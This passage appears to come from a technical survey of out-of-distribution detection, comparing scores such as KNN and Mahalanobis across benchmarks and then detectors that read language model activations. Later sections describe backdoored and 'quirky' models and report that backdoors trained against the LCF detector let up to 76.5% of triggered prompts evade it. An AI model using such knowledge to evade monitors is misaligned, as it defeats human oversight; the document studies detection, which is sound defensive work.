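A weighted average of AUROCs across OOD datasets is the AUROC against a mixture of those datasets with the same weights. The same holds for FPR95 if the threshold depends only on ID inputs. It doesn't hold under the other convention, which sets the threshold to detect 95% of OOD inputs, because that threshold depends on the mixture.

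Whoever averages the results chooses the weights, and so chooses an out-distribution. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs of 71.10% (near) and 90.18% (far) for KNN, and 76.99% and 86.38% for the relative Mahalanobis score. Their averages are

KNN: 71.10 + 19.08w

Relative Mahalanobis: 76.99 + 9.39w

and they cross at w = 5.89/9.69, or about 0.61. If the two groups count equally, the relative Mahalanobis score leads by 81.7% to 80.6%. If 80% of OOD inputs are far, KNN leads by 86.4% to 84.5%.

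OpenOOD has two near-OOD and three far-OOD datasets for ImageNet. Weighting the datasets equally gives a far-OOD weight of w = 0.6, almost exactly the crossing point, where the relative Mahalanobis score averages 82.62% and KNN averages 82.55%. Adding one more far-OOD dataset with typical results would put KNN ahead without any change to the detectors or the ID data.

Weighting also affects results within a single dataset. According to a note in *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*, from the OOD detection library pytorch-ood, pooling all NINCO images gives slightly different results from the original paper, which averages over classes. Pooling gives more weight to classes with more images. Pooling the whole near-OOD group would have a much larger effect, because SSB-hard would make up 89% of the images.

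None of these weights is wrong, and an engineer who knows roughly which unfamiliar inputs to expect can choose weights to match. But ranking first under one set of weights doesn't show that a method works without assumptions about OOD inputs, because the weights are such an assumption.

### Rankings across networks

In OpenOOD, the ranking of methods also changes with the ID data and the network. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

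| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0 / 90.7% | 83.3 / 90.1% | 76.0 / 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7% | 61.9 / 74.7% | 55.4 / 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2% | 82.6 / 88.1% | 77.0 / 86.4% |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0% | 81.6 / 93.2% | 71.1 / 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5% | 82.4 / 93.9% | 78.2 / 95.7% |

ASH, which removes small activations before computing the class scores, is the best of these five on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method performs best everywhere. Whether a method is parametric also predicts little about its performance. On ImageNet-1K with near-OOD data, the two Gaussian scores differ by 21.6 points, while one of them, the relative Mahalanobis score, differs from the nonparametric KNN by only 5.9.

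Two training methods in the same benchmark, VOS and NPOS, allow a more direct look at an assumption-free claim. Both train a network with outliers synthesised from ID activations, but only VOS fits Gaussians to choose them. Lu and colleagues say this difference makes NPOS more flexible and general. NPOS had a higher AUROC than VOS for near-OOD data on CIFAR-10 (89.8% against 87.7%) and far-OOD data on ImageNet-200 (94.5% against 91.0%), but a lower AUROC for near-OOD data on CIFAR-100 (78.4% against 80.9%) and ImageNet-200 (79.4% against 82.5%). NPOS also trains the network without the usual final classifier, so these differences don't isolate the effect of dropping the Gaussians.

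The largest comparison of KNN with Gaussian scores comes from Müller and Hein, who tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on the five OpenOOD datasets. The plain Mahalanobis score had a lower average FPR95 than KNN on 35 of the classifiers. Mahalanobis++, which normalises the activations as KNN does, beat KNN on all 44, by 2.5 to 28.2 points.

In 2022, Sun and colleagues found that KNN performed much better than the plain Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer. Either method can outperform the other, even when the architecture is fixed. The table lists the average FPR95 for six classifiers that Müller and Hein tested, all B/16 vision transformers.

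| ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet accuracy | KNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| augreg, ImageNet-21K pretraining | 84.5% | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| augreg2, ImageNet-21K pretraining | 85.1% | 47.5% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Original, ImageNet-21K pretraining | 81.8% | 38.6% | 30.9% | 27.5% |
| miil, ImageNet-21K pretraining | 84.3% | 45.0% | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| augreg, no ImageNet-21K pretraining | 79.2% | 65.5% | 49.6% | 48.0% |
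| CLIP pretraining on images and text | 86.2% | 35.6% | 43.2% | 28.1% |

KNN beat the plain Mahalanobis score on three of the six networks and lost on the other three. A paper that tested only the augreg2 network could report that KNN works better because it makes no Gaussian assumption. If it tested only the first augreg network, it could conclude that the Gaussian assumption improves the score by 29 points.

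The ranking of methods also differed between two ResNet-50s. In OpenOOD, KNN was far ahead of the plain Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy. Müller and Hein used one with 80.9% accuracy, on which the Mahalanobis score did better, with an FPR95 of 49.5% compared with 67.8% for KNN. ReAct, which clips large activations, did well on the first network but had an FPR95 of 99.4% on the second. The two studies use different measures, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

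On a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, the kind of network that suits KNN best, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 95.5% without normalised activations and 44.5% with them, compared with 47.0% for KNN. Comparing KNN with the unnormalised Mahalanobis score on this network would therefore mostly measure the effect of normalisation.

Results on CIFAR-100 were closer. KNN beat the plain Mahalanobis score on six of eight networks, the reverse of the pattern on ImageNet. Müller and Hein write that Mahalanobis++ outperforms KNN in every case they considered, but their figures for a ResNet-34 are practically tied, at 74.51% for Mahalanobis++ and 74.44% for KNN.

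Averages over networks hide another kind of reversal. The next table summarises the FPR95 over the 44 ImageNet classifiers.

| Score | Average | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 17.7% | 52.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 19.7% | 95.5% |
| KNN | 48.9% | 25.8% | 77.8% |
| Energy after ReAct | 51.0% | 22.4% | 99.6% |
| ASH-S | 90.7% | 40.6% | 99.9% |

The plain Mahalanobis score performs better than KNN on average but worse in the worst case, so someone who must choose a detector before seeing the network might prefer KNN. Mahalanobis++ outperforms both on average and in the worst case, although it relies explicitly on Gaussians with a shared covariance. KNN's weaker assumption about the distribution's shape did not make it more reliable here than a Gaussian score with the same normalisation.

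### A statistical comparison of 22 scores

Small differences in such tables may be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, for example, the near-OOD AUROC of the Mahalanobis score in OpenOOD had a standard deviation of 2.4 points over three training runs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use significance tests to find which differences are consistent.

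The study compared 22 scores, half computed from the classifier's outputs and half from its penultimate activations. The networks were a VGG-13, an older convolutional design trained from scratch in three ways, and a fine-tuned vision transformer. The study used five random seeds for each combination of network and training method on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

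Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how far each OOD dataset lies from the ID data in the activation space of CLIP, a network trained on images and text. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the datasets into near, mid and far groups. This avoids defining a hard dataset as one on which the tested detectors fail. But, as they acknowledge, datasets that are close in CLIP's activation space may not be close in the classifier's. Their six OOD datasets also include a resized version of LSUN, which Zhang and colleagues left out of OpenOOD because obvious artefacts make it too easy to detect.

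For each OOD dataset and training set-up, the study ranks the 22 scores from best to worst. A Friedman test then checks whether their average ranks differ more than expected by chance. If they do, Conover's test compares the scores in pairs at the 5% significance level, and the study reports groups of scores that include the best one and don't differ significantly from each other.

With 22 scores there are 231 pairs, so about 12 would differ significantly by chance if all the scores were equally good. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that every score they name in a winning group stays there under a stricter correction, but other scores may then join the groups. Their results are therefore better evidence for including a score among the best than for excluding one.

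The winning scores depended on the network and the OOD data. With the VGG-13, the energy score and the highest class score did best on near-OOD data. On mid-OOD and far-OOD data, the winners were mostly scores that use distances to class prototypes or decision boundaries, along with NNGuide on far-OOD data. With the vision transformer, no family of scores led on near-OOD data. On mid-OOD data, the reconstruction error of kernel PCA was in the winning group for three of the four ID datasets. The leading scores on far-OOD data included two that measure how far an activation lies outside the main directions of the ID data.

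Merging the mid and far groups, as in OpenOOD's two-way split, changes these conclusions. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, eight methods were statistically tied for best on the merged group. With separate groups, kernel PCA was best on mid-OOD data and the two residual scores were best on far-OOD data.

Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons with the VGG-13 and 61% with the vision transformer, but it was rarely among the best-performing scores. In a supplementary test on ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more than any other score, compared with 6% for the plain score. Müller and Hein's results for ImageNet therefore don't fully carry over to smaller datasets. The study didn't include KNN among its 22 scores, so it can't show how KNN compares with them.

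These rankings use the area under a risk-coverage curve rather than AUROC. The curve shows how the risk from wrong predictions changes as the detector accepts more inputs. The comparison leaves out ID images that the classifier gets wrong. In 83% of 48 cases, the winner remained in the winning group under FPR95, so most of the conclusions don't depend on the choice of measure.

Training alone can also change how detectors rank. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks with eight OOD datasets. No detector was best for all the training recipes.

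If the best score depends on the network, an engineer might choose one by measuring the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this with eight measures of neural collapse. Neural collapse is the tendency, in a trained classifier, for the activations of each class to cluster around the class mean and for those means to align with the weights of the final layer. They fitted a model to the VGG-13 results and used it to shortlist about eight scores for each ResNet-18, without any OOD data for that network.

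On near-OOD data, the best score on the shortlist fell an average of 0.93 units short of the best of all 22, while the strongest single score fell 2.08 short. Part of this gain came from having several scores to choose from, since the best score on a random shortlist of the same size fell 1.46 short. The engineer would still have to pick one of the eight shortlisted scores. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones, so for now the method selects detectors well only across similar convolutional networks.

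### What tuning brings in

Most detectors have adjustable settings, and using OOD images to choose them gives the detector information about p_out. Even one binary setting can make a large difference. In Zhang and Wischik's example of OOD values clustered narrowly around zero, the density score has an AUROC of 0.06. If its designer adds a setting that can reverse the ranking and chooses the value that works better on a few OOD validation inputs, the AUROC rises to 0.94. The density estimate hasn't changed, so the whole improvement comes from information about the outliers.

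According to Zhang and colleagues, several earlier papers, including the original paper on the Mahalanobis score, chose their settings using the test data. OpenOOD 1.5 instead provides separate validation images whose classes don't appear in the test sets, and selects the settings with the highest AUROC on them. This prevents a detector from being tuned to the test classes, but the validation images still resemble some of the test images. For CIFAR, they come from 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies a near-OOD test set. For ImageNet, they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies a far-OOD test set.

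ID data alone can guide some of these choices, but often not towards better detection:

- **The number of neighbours, k.** An engineer could choose the k whose density estimate best predicts held-out ID activations. This makes the density estimate more accurate, which helps only if low density indicates an OOD input.
- **The layer.** Early layers worked better for rulers and annotations in medical images, but ID data don't reveal whether later OOD inputs will contain artefacts or unknown classes.
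- **The clipping level.** ID images show how much accuracy clipping costs but not how much it improves detection, which is why the designers of ReAct also needed noise images.
- **The regularisation of a covariance matrix.** Held-out ID activations show which amount fits best, but as Li and colleagues found, a worse fit can give better detection.

Another option is to hide some known classes and tune the detector to find them. This requires no outside images, but it assumes that future OOD inputs will resemble a missing class. It would give no information about black images from a covered camera.

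The same dependence is easier to see with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about a set of auxiliary images. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues took these images from 597 ImageNet classes that don't occur in the OOD test sets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 88.3% on near-OOD data, compared with 80.3% for the highest class probability after ordinary training. On far-OOD data the gain was smaller, from 77.8% to 81.4%. The auxiliary images are photographs of objects, like the near-OOD images but unlike the digits and textures in the far-OOD data. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure improved near-OOD detection by 1.5 points but worsened far-OOD detection by 1.1 points.

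### A fair test

Testing whether a score succeeds because of its weaker assumptions requires keeping everything else the same. Every score should receive the same activations with the same normalisation, or each should be tested with and without normalisation. Müller and Hein's comparison of KNN with Mahalanobis++ meets this condition, but any comparison of KNN with the plain Mahalanobis score mixes the effect of the density model with that of normalisation.

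Even when detectors start from the same input vectors, a benchmark may not show why one does better. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their detector, ZIO, with 40 others on more than 14,700 tissue slides. All of them start from the same vectors, which large pathology models compute for each slide or part of a slide. But for the other detectors, Kahya and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on these vectors, because many need intermediate layers or gradients. ZIO compares the vectors directly with class prototypes and also uses text descriptions of the classes. Its advantage could come from the text, from skipping the ResNet-18, or from the score itself.

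Tuning should use only ID data; otherwise, it should count as part of the method's assumptions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned the scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* on ID data alone, whereas OpenOOD's automatic search uses OOD images. The Mahalanobis scores in Müller and Hein's comparison have no settings to tune, so their advantage over KNN is harder to attribute to information about the test sets.

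Results from a single network are also too little evidence, because the ranking of methods often changes between networks. All three studies use several architectures, but Krumpl and colleagues isolate the effect of training better because they hold the architecture fixed. A test should report the worst results as well as the average, both across networks and across kinds of OOD input. NINCO's unit tests help with this, as do separate results for near-OOD and far-OOD data.

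Even in a benchmark with varied real networks, the distribution of the activations is unknown, so a detector may do poorly because it assumes the wrong distribution, because it has too little data or because the choice of OOD images was unlucky. Synthetic activations remove this ambiguity because their distribution is known. Maciejewski and colleagues used them to study how a Gaussian score fails when data are scarce, but their ID data were Gaussian too. A test of an assumption-free claim would also need ID data from non-Gaussian distributions.

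Suppose two-dimensional ID activations lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, and OOD activations lie close to its centre. The fitted mean is at the centre and the variance in each direction is ½, so every ID activation has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 2 and the OOD activations have distances near 0. Under the Gaussian score, every OOD activation looks more normal than every ID one, so the AUROC is 0. With 1,000 training points and k = 10, the distance to the 10th-nearest neighbour is about 0.03 on the circle and 1 at the centre, so KNN has an AUROC of 1.

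Now suppose ID activations are Gaussian with 101 independent coordinates, of which 100 have standard deviation 1 and the last has standard deviation 0.01. OOD activations differ only by a shift of 0.1 in the last coordinate. With a well-estimated covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance for ID activations has a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 14. The shift raises this mean by 100, which gives an AUROC of nearly 1. For KNN, the squared distance between two activations is typically around 200, and the shift adds only about 0.01, so the AUROC is about 0.5 unless the training set is astronomically large.

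Neither score normalises the activations or uses OOD data for tuning in these examples. The circle violates the Gaussian assumption about shape, and the second example shows that KNN assumes a unit of distance means the same in every direction. A designer could combine the two scores to handle both cases, but would have to choose how to weight them.

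## Detectors on language model activations

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, where the anomaly is a picture of something unfamiliar. In a language model, the anomaly may be a behaviour instead. A phrase in an ordinary-looking prompt can trigger answers the model's developers never intended, and the model can also reply normally to a strange prompt.

Detectors for language models usually read the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Each transformer layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Many detectors use the last token's vector, which can carry information from all the text before it.

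### Unusual reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection to catch anomalous behaviour by flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of finding out what a model knows.) On the training data, the predicted images show a diamond in its vault because the diamond is there. On a new input, the model might predict the same images because a thief will tamper with the cameras.

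Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output. For a new input x*, ARC asks how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation of f on the training data. Under this definition, an outlier can be normal if the model handles it in the usual way, and an innocuous training input can be anomalous.

ARC wants to answer this question by explaining how the model's weights produce its outputs, but acknowledges that it has no adequate definition of such an explanation yet. As a simpler substitute, experiments have mostly checked whether the activations are unusual.

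### Alice and Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this substitute on models with two known behaviours. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, city populations, science and other subjects. Each prompt named a character, and the models learned to answer correctly when the name was "Alice-like" and to follow a faulty rule that sometimes gives the right answer when it was "Bob-like".

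An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. The research group EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 95% for that version. Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve and with twelve Bob-like names. With Mistral and the Mahalanobis score, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition.

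Several of the scores are also used with image classifiers, including the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor (LOF). Others first transform the activations. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and one score counts how many of these features were never active in the reference data. The normalising flow in this comparison maps activations to a Laplace distribution with independent coordinates.

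On Llama, LOF had an average AUROC of 76.2%, the Mahalanobis distance 74.1% and the autoencoder count 73.7%. The flow's own density reached only 58.1%, but a Mahalanobis distance computed on its output reached 73.7%. The flow had learned the distribution of the original Llama model's activations, and EleutherAI suggests that fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted the activations away from that distribution.

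The scores also tended to do well or badly on the same tasks and layers. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of LOF and 0.99 with that of the autoencoder count. As with image classifiers, dropping the Gaussian assumption made little difference by itself. LOF's small lead on Llama depends on three tasks on which the model didn't learn to treat the two kinds of name differently. Without those tasks, the averages would be 84.3% for LOF and 85.7% for the Mahalanobis distance.

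The table gives AUROCs for LOF and for quantum entropy, a score that also uses unlabelled test prompts, including Bob's. Quantum entropy rescales the activations with the reference covariance, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test data vary most. An asterisk marks the tasks that Llama failed to learn.

| Task | LOF, Mistral | LOF, Llama | Quantum entropy, Mistral | Quantum entropy, Llama |
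|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 99.3% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Population | 98.7% | 58.1% | 100% | 53.8% |
| Hemisphere* | 84.6% | 58.3% | 100% | 62.2% |
| Sentiment | 65.8% | 48.8% | 97.5% | 78.9% |
| Natural language inference* | 51.3% | 55.8% | 81.4% | 57.1% |
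| Science questions (SciQ)* | 61.9% | 57.2% | 63.7% | 38.6% |

No detector worked on every task. Nearly all did well on arithmetic. On population questions, however, Llama learned both behaviours and even quantum entropy performed close to chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

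Using the test data improved detection more than changing the assumed distribution did. On Mistral, the average AUROC was 93.6% for quantum entropy, compared with 81.6% for the Mahalanobis distance and 84.6% for LOF. Quantum entropy also uses the unlabelled test prompts, which contain information about the out-distribution that the other two scores lack. This information becomes available only once anomalies have started to occur, so it can't help detect the first one.

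Changing the features could also greatly affect detection. Johnston and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much the model's answer would change if they replaced the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) with its average. On natural language inference with Mistral, LOF had an AUROC of 51.3% on activations and 95.7% on these estimated effects. On sentiment, LOF did worse on the estimated effects (43.2%) than on activations (65.8%).

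### Distance between the contexts

EleutherAI looked for the cause of Llama's poor results by measuring how far apart the two contexts lie in the residual stream. Let μ_A and μ_B be the mean activations of the Alice and Bob test prompts at one layer, and Σ the covariance of all these prompts together. The separation is

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ).

S predicted the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance well, and S was lower for Llama than for Mistral. Johnston and colleagues reported that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

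A simplified case shows why a detector might start to work in this range. Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance, and the Alice prompts match the reference data. With S = 0.01, the two means are 6.4 standard deviations apart, so a classifier trained on labelled examples could separate the contexts almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis score would have an AUROC of only about 62%, because the difference adds 41 to a squared distance that already averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of 91. With S = 0.1, the difference adds 410 and the AUROC is 99.9%. Real activations have very unequal variances, so the close match may be partly luck. But the example shows that a detector can fail even if the activations clearly distinguish the two behaviours, because it has no information about the direction in which they differ.

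Computing S requires labelled anomalies, so researchers can use it to explain failures but not to predict them. EleutherAI found only weak correlations between S and measures based on the model's outputs.

Llama's weaker quirky behaviour explains part of the difference between the models. Llama was less confident and drifted more towards the correct answers in Bob contexts. EleutherAI nevertheless calls it "unambiguously quirky" on the tasks where detection was hard, and concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. Llama was the more capable model, but two models aren't enough to show that detection gets harder as capability rises. EleutherAI has since given the work lower priority.

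### Causes and effects of anomalies

Johnston and colleagues contrast their approach with backdoor detection. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has trained a model to show when a trigger appears. Backdoor detectors typically assume that the trigger is a rare word or pattern. Johnston and colleagues write that anomaly detection "avoids making assumptions about how anomalous behaviour might arise".

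Using a Mahalanobis distance to detect anomalies requires no theory of what triggers them, but it does require an assumption about their effect on the network. Johnston and colleagues hypothesise that anomalous examples produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behaviour. Sun and colleagues made the same kind of assumption when they expected OOD images to lie far from the training data. On the Llama population task, the outlier hypothesis failed for every feature and score compared.

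The detectors also need normal behaviour to produce similar activations in the reference data and in use, which the experiment deliberately makes difficult. In EleutherAI's plots of the population task, hard Alice questions are clearly separated from easy ones along the second principal component of a middle layer. A threshold set on the easy questions could therefore flag many hard ones that the model answers normally. SciQ is an extreme case, because the correct answer is "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

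Even a successful detector might be responding to the input rather than the behaviour, because every Bob prompt still contains a Bob-like name. The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on those where they disagree. For LOF on Mistral, the AUROCs were 84.1% and 80.7%, respectively. A detector of either an unusual process or the names should work even when the answer happens to be right, so this result doesn't show which one the detectors pick up.

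### Conflicting expectations in 2026

Detectors published in 2026 use more specific assumptions about where anomalies appear, and these assumptions conflict. Llorente-Saguer's LatentBiopsy assumes that harmful prompts lie at an unusual angle to the main direction of variation (*The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, 2026). Min, Pham and Sun look for unusual changes between layers, mainly in coordinates that normally vary little (*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026). Li, Li and colleagues keep only the most variable coordinates in a model that processes images and text (*Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation*, 2026). Chen, Kur and colleagues assume that similar safe inputs activate the same few features (*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, 2026).

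| Detector | Normal data | Assumed sign of an anomaly | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentBiopsy | 200 everyday instructions | Unusual angle to the direction of greatest variance | Layer, number of directions |
| Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints (LCF) | 200 clean prompts, or 80 per test for prompt injection | Unusual change between layers, mostly in low-variance coordinates | Signal, scaling, weighting of layers |
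| Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation (LAKE) | 64 normal images | Unusual values in the 100 highest-variance coordinates | Layers, number of coordinates, weight of text score |
| FreqMask-KM (Chen and colleagues) | Pool of about 206,000 safe examples | Distance from the nearest cluster in commonly active features | Layer, autoencoder, numbers of clusters and features |

### A Gaussian over one angle

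LatentBiopsy reduces the whole distributional model to one dimension. It finds c, the first principal component of the last-token activations of 200 safe prompts, and computes the angle between c and a new activation z,

θ = arccos(z · c / ‖z‖).

It then fits a Gaussian to the safe prompts' angles and uses the negative log-likelihood as the score. This score ranks prompts by |θ − μ_0|, their distance from the mean safe angle μ_0, so any symmetric distribution with a single peak at μ_0 would give the same ranking. The choice of a Gaussian matters only if someone uses the fitted distribution to set a threshold.

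Llorente-Saguer tested the detector on six small models from two Qwen families, using 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset. It distinguished these from ordinary prompts with an AUROC between 93.7% and 96.4%. It worked almost equally well on models whose ability to refuse requests had been removed. A simpler baseline, the cosine similarity to the mean safe activation, did up to 5 points worse on four models and slightly better on the other two.

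The published statistics also allow a rough check of the Gaussian assumption. In the Qwen3.5 base model, safe prompts have a mean angle of 1.16 radians with a standard deviation of 0.27, while harmful prompts cluster tightly around 1.81, about 2.4 standard deviations away. Under a Gaussian, 1.7% of safe prompts would fall at least that far from the mean, giving an AUROC of about 98.3%. The measured AUROC of 96.4% implies that about 3.6% do, so the tails contain roughly twice as many safe prompts as a Gaussian would give.

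Llorente-Saguer reports that harmful prompts have larger angles than safe ones in the Qwen3.5 models and smaller angles in the Qwen2.5 models, and treats this as a difference between the families. But the reversal may come from the sign of the principal component c, which is arbitrary. Replacing c with −c changes every angle θ to π − θ, which would turn the Qwen3.5 means of 1.16 for safe prompts and 1.81 for harmful ones into 1.98 and 1.33. The corresponding Qwen2.5 means are 1.82 and 1.36. The sign doesn't affect the score, because deviations in both directions count equally.

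### Low-variance or high-variance coordinates

LCF starts from the change in the residual stream at each layer, δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l, where h_l is the last token's vector at layer l. From 200 clean prompts, Min and colleagues estimate the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate of δ_l. They then compute

s_l = ‖(δ_l − μ_l) / σ_l‖,

a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates. A second Mahalanobis distance combines the values of s_l from all layers. Dividing by σ_l gives the most weight to coordinates that clean prompts barely change, where Min and colleagues expect misbehaviour to show.

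The tests of LCF covered 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor attack. On average, 0.9% of triggered prompts got past LCF on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B. CleanGen, which needs a second, clean model, let through 3.7% on Qwen and 12.3% on Gemma. CleanGen did better on Llama-3-8B, where it let through 1.3% and LCF let through 4.2%. LCF's average on Llama excludes one model that showed the backdoor behaviour even on clean prompts, and including it raises the average to 9.4%.

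Li and colleagues argue for the opposite choice in their study of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. They think coordinates that hardly vary on normal data mostly reflect dormant concepts or background noise, while a defect disturbs the coordinates that vary most. Their method, LAKE, keeps the 100 most variable coordinates and uses cosine similarity to compare each patch of an image with patches from normal images. It combines the resulting similarity score with one based on text descriptions of normal and anomalous objects.

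On MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of industrial products, LAKE reached an AUROC of 94.7%, compared with 92.2% for the best baseline. With 100 random coordinates, the AUROC fell to 81.6%, which shows that selecting by variance helped. A comparison with the lowest-variance coordinates would have tested the disputed assumption more directly. Li and colleagues also used MVTec-AD to compare settings for the number of coordinates and the weight of the text score, so its defective images could have influenced the settings they chose.

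The two results can both be right, because they come from different models, inputs and anomalies, but neither assumption can serve as a general rule. Even on language models, low-variance directions aren't always best for detection. LatentBiopsy's reference direction is the one with the highest variance, and a variant with two directions worked best when Llorente-Saguer kept only the ten highest-variance dimensions.

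Combining all layers also involves an assumption. Min and colleagues found the strongest signs of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) in early layers, of injected instructions in middle layers, and of backdoors mostly in later layers. LCF avoids having to choose a layer by combining them all, but this can dilute a strong signal. For one backdoor on Qwen2.5-14B, the combined score missed 10% of triggered prompts, although the best single layer had an AUROC of 98.9%.

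An attacker who knows how a detector computes its score can exploit the detector's assumptions. When Min and colleagues trained backdoors on Llama-3 to keep LCF's distance small, moderate pressure had no effect. Under the strongest pressure they tried, one of three attacks got 76.5% of its triggered prompts past the detector, while the other two got 16.5% and 4.0% past it. Such attacks produce in practice the kind of out-distribution used in impossibility theorems to defeat a given detector.

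### Local sparsity

Chen and colleagues look for structure that would make high-dimensional detection easier. For some of their models, a sparse autoencoder turns 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active for a typical input. They assume local sparsity, meaning that inputs near a given safe input together activate only a small share of all features. In Llama 3, half of the clusters of safe examples needed 22 or fewer principal components to explain 90% of their variance, even though the feature space has thousands of dimensions.

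FreqMask-KM groups the safe examples into clusters by their features and keeps the features that are active most often. It scores an input by summing its absolute differences from the nearest cluster's centre over these features. LearnedMask-LoRA learns a selection of features and a small adjustment to the autoencoder for each cluster, and uses the reconstruction error as its score. The table gives the average AUROC over three kinds of unsafe text (harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks). The linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples.

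| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 76.2% | 79.4% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 98.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 91.4% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 91.2% | 91.3% | 90.6% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.5% | 91.7% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 90.0% | 91.9% | 84.3% | 92.5% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85.6% | 90.4% | 90.1% | 86.1% | 98.3% |

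Across the five larger models, LearnedMask-LoRA averaged 90.9%, FreqMask-KM 90.4%, the Gaussian mixture 90.3% and the Mahalanobis distance 89.3%. The sparse methods are competitive, but the results don't establish that detection depends on local sparsity. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, either by design or implicitly. If success with an ordinary Gaussian counts as implicit use, the experiments can hardly refute this claim. FreqMask-KM also uses the same features for every cluster. A version that selected the most frequent features separately for each cluster, which is closer to the idea of local sparsity, averaged only 79.0%.

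With 5% false alarms, FreqMask-KM caught only 45.7% of unsafe examples on Llama 3, while the linear probe caught 90.5%.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the clusters and features, a detector fitted to enough safe data makes nearly the same decisions on safe inputs as one fitted to the true safe distribution. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch unsafe inputs, because that also depends on how unsafe inputs are distributed.

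### Safe prompts that differ in topic or style

A detector fitted to safe text learns the text's topics, format and phrasing as well as its safety. If the unsafe test prompts also differ in these respects, a high AUROC may mostly reflect those differences rather than harm. This problem is especially likely with LatentBiopsy. Its safe prompts come from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and Llorente-Saguer suggests that the harmful AdvBench prompts cluster tightly because they share a narrow template.

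LatentBiopsy also separated AdvBench perfectly from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with aggressive wording, in all six models. The detector therefore does not merely react to violent words, but XSTest also has its own style. The separation stayed perfect at every layer and with the smallest sets of safe prompts tested, as one would expect if the detector recognised a template. Comparing harmful and harmless requests written in the same format would be a stronger test. Llorente-Saguer proposes a more varied set of harmful prompts as the next step.

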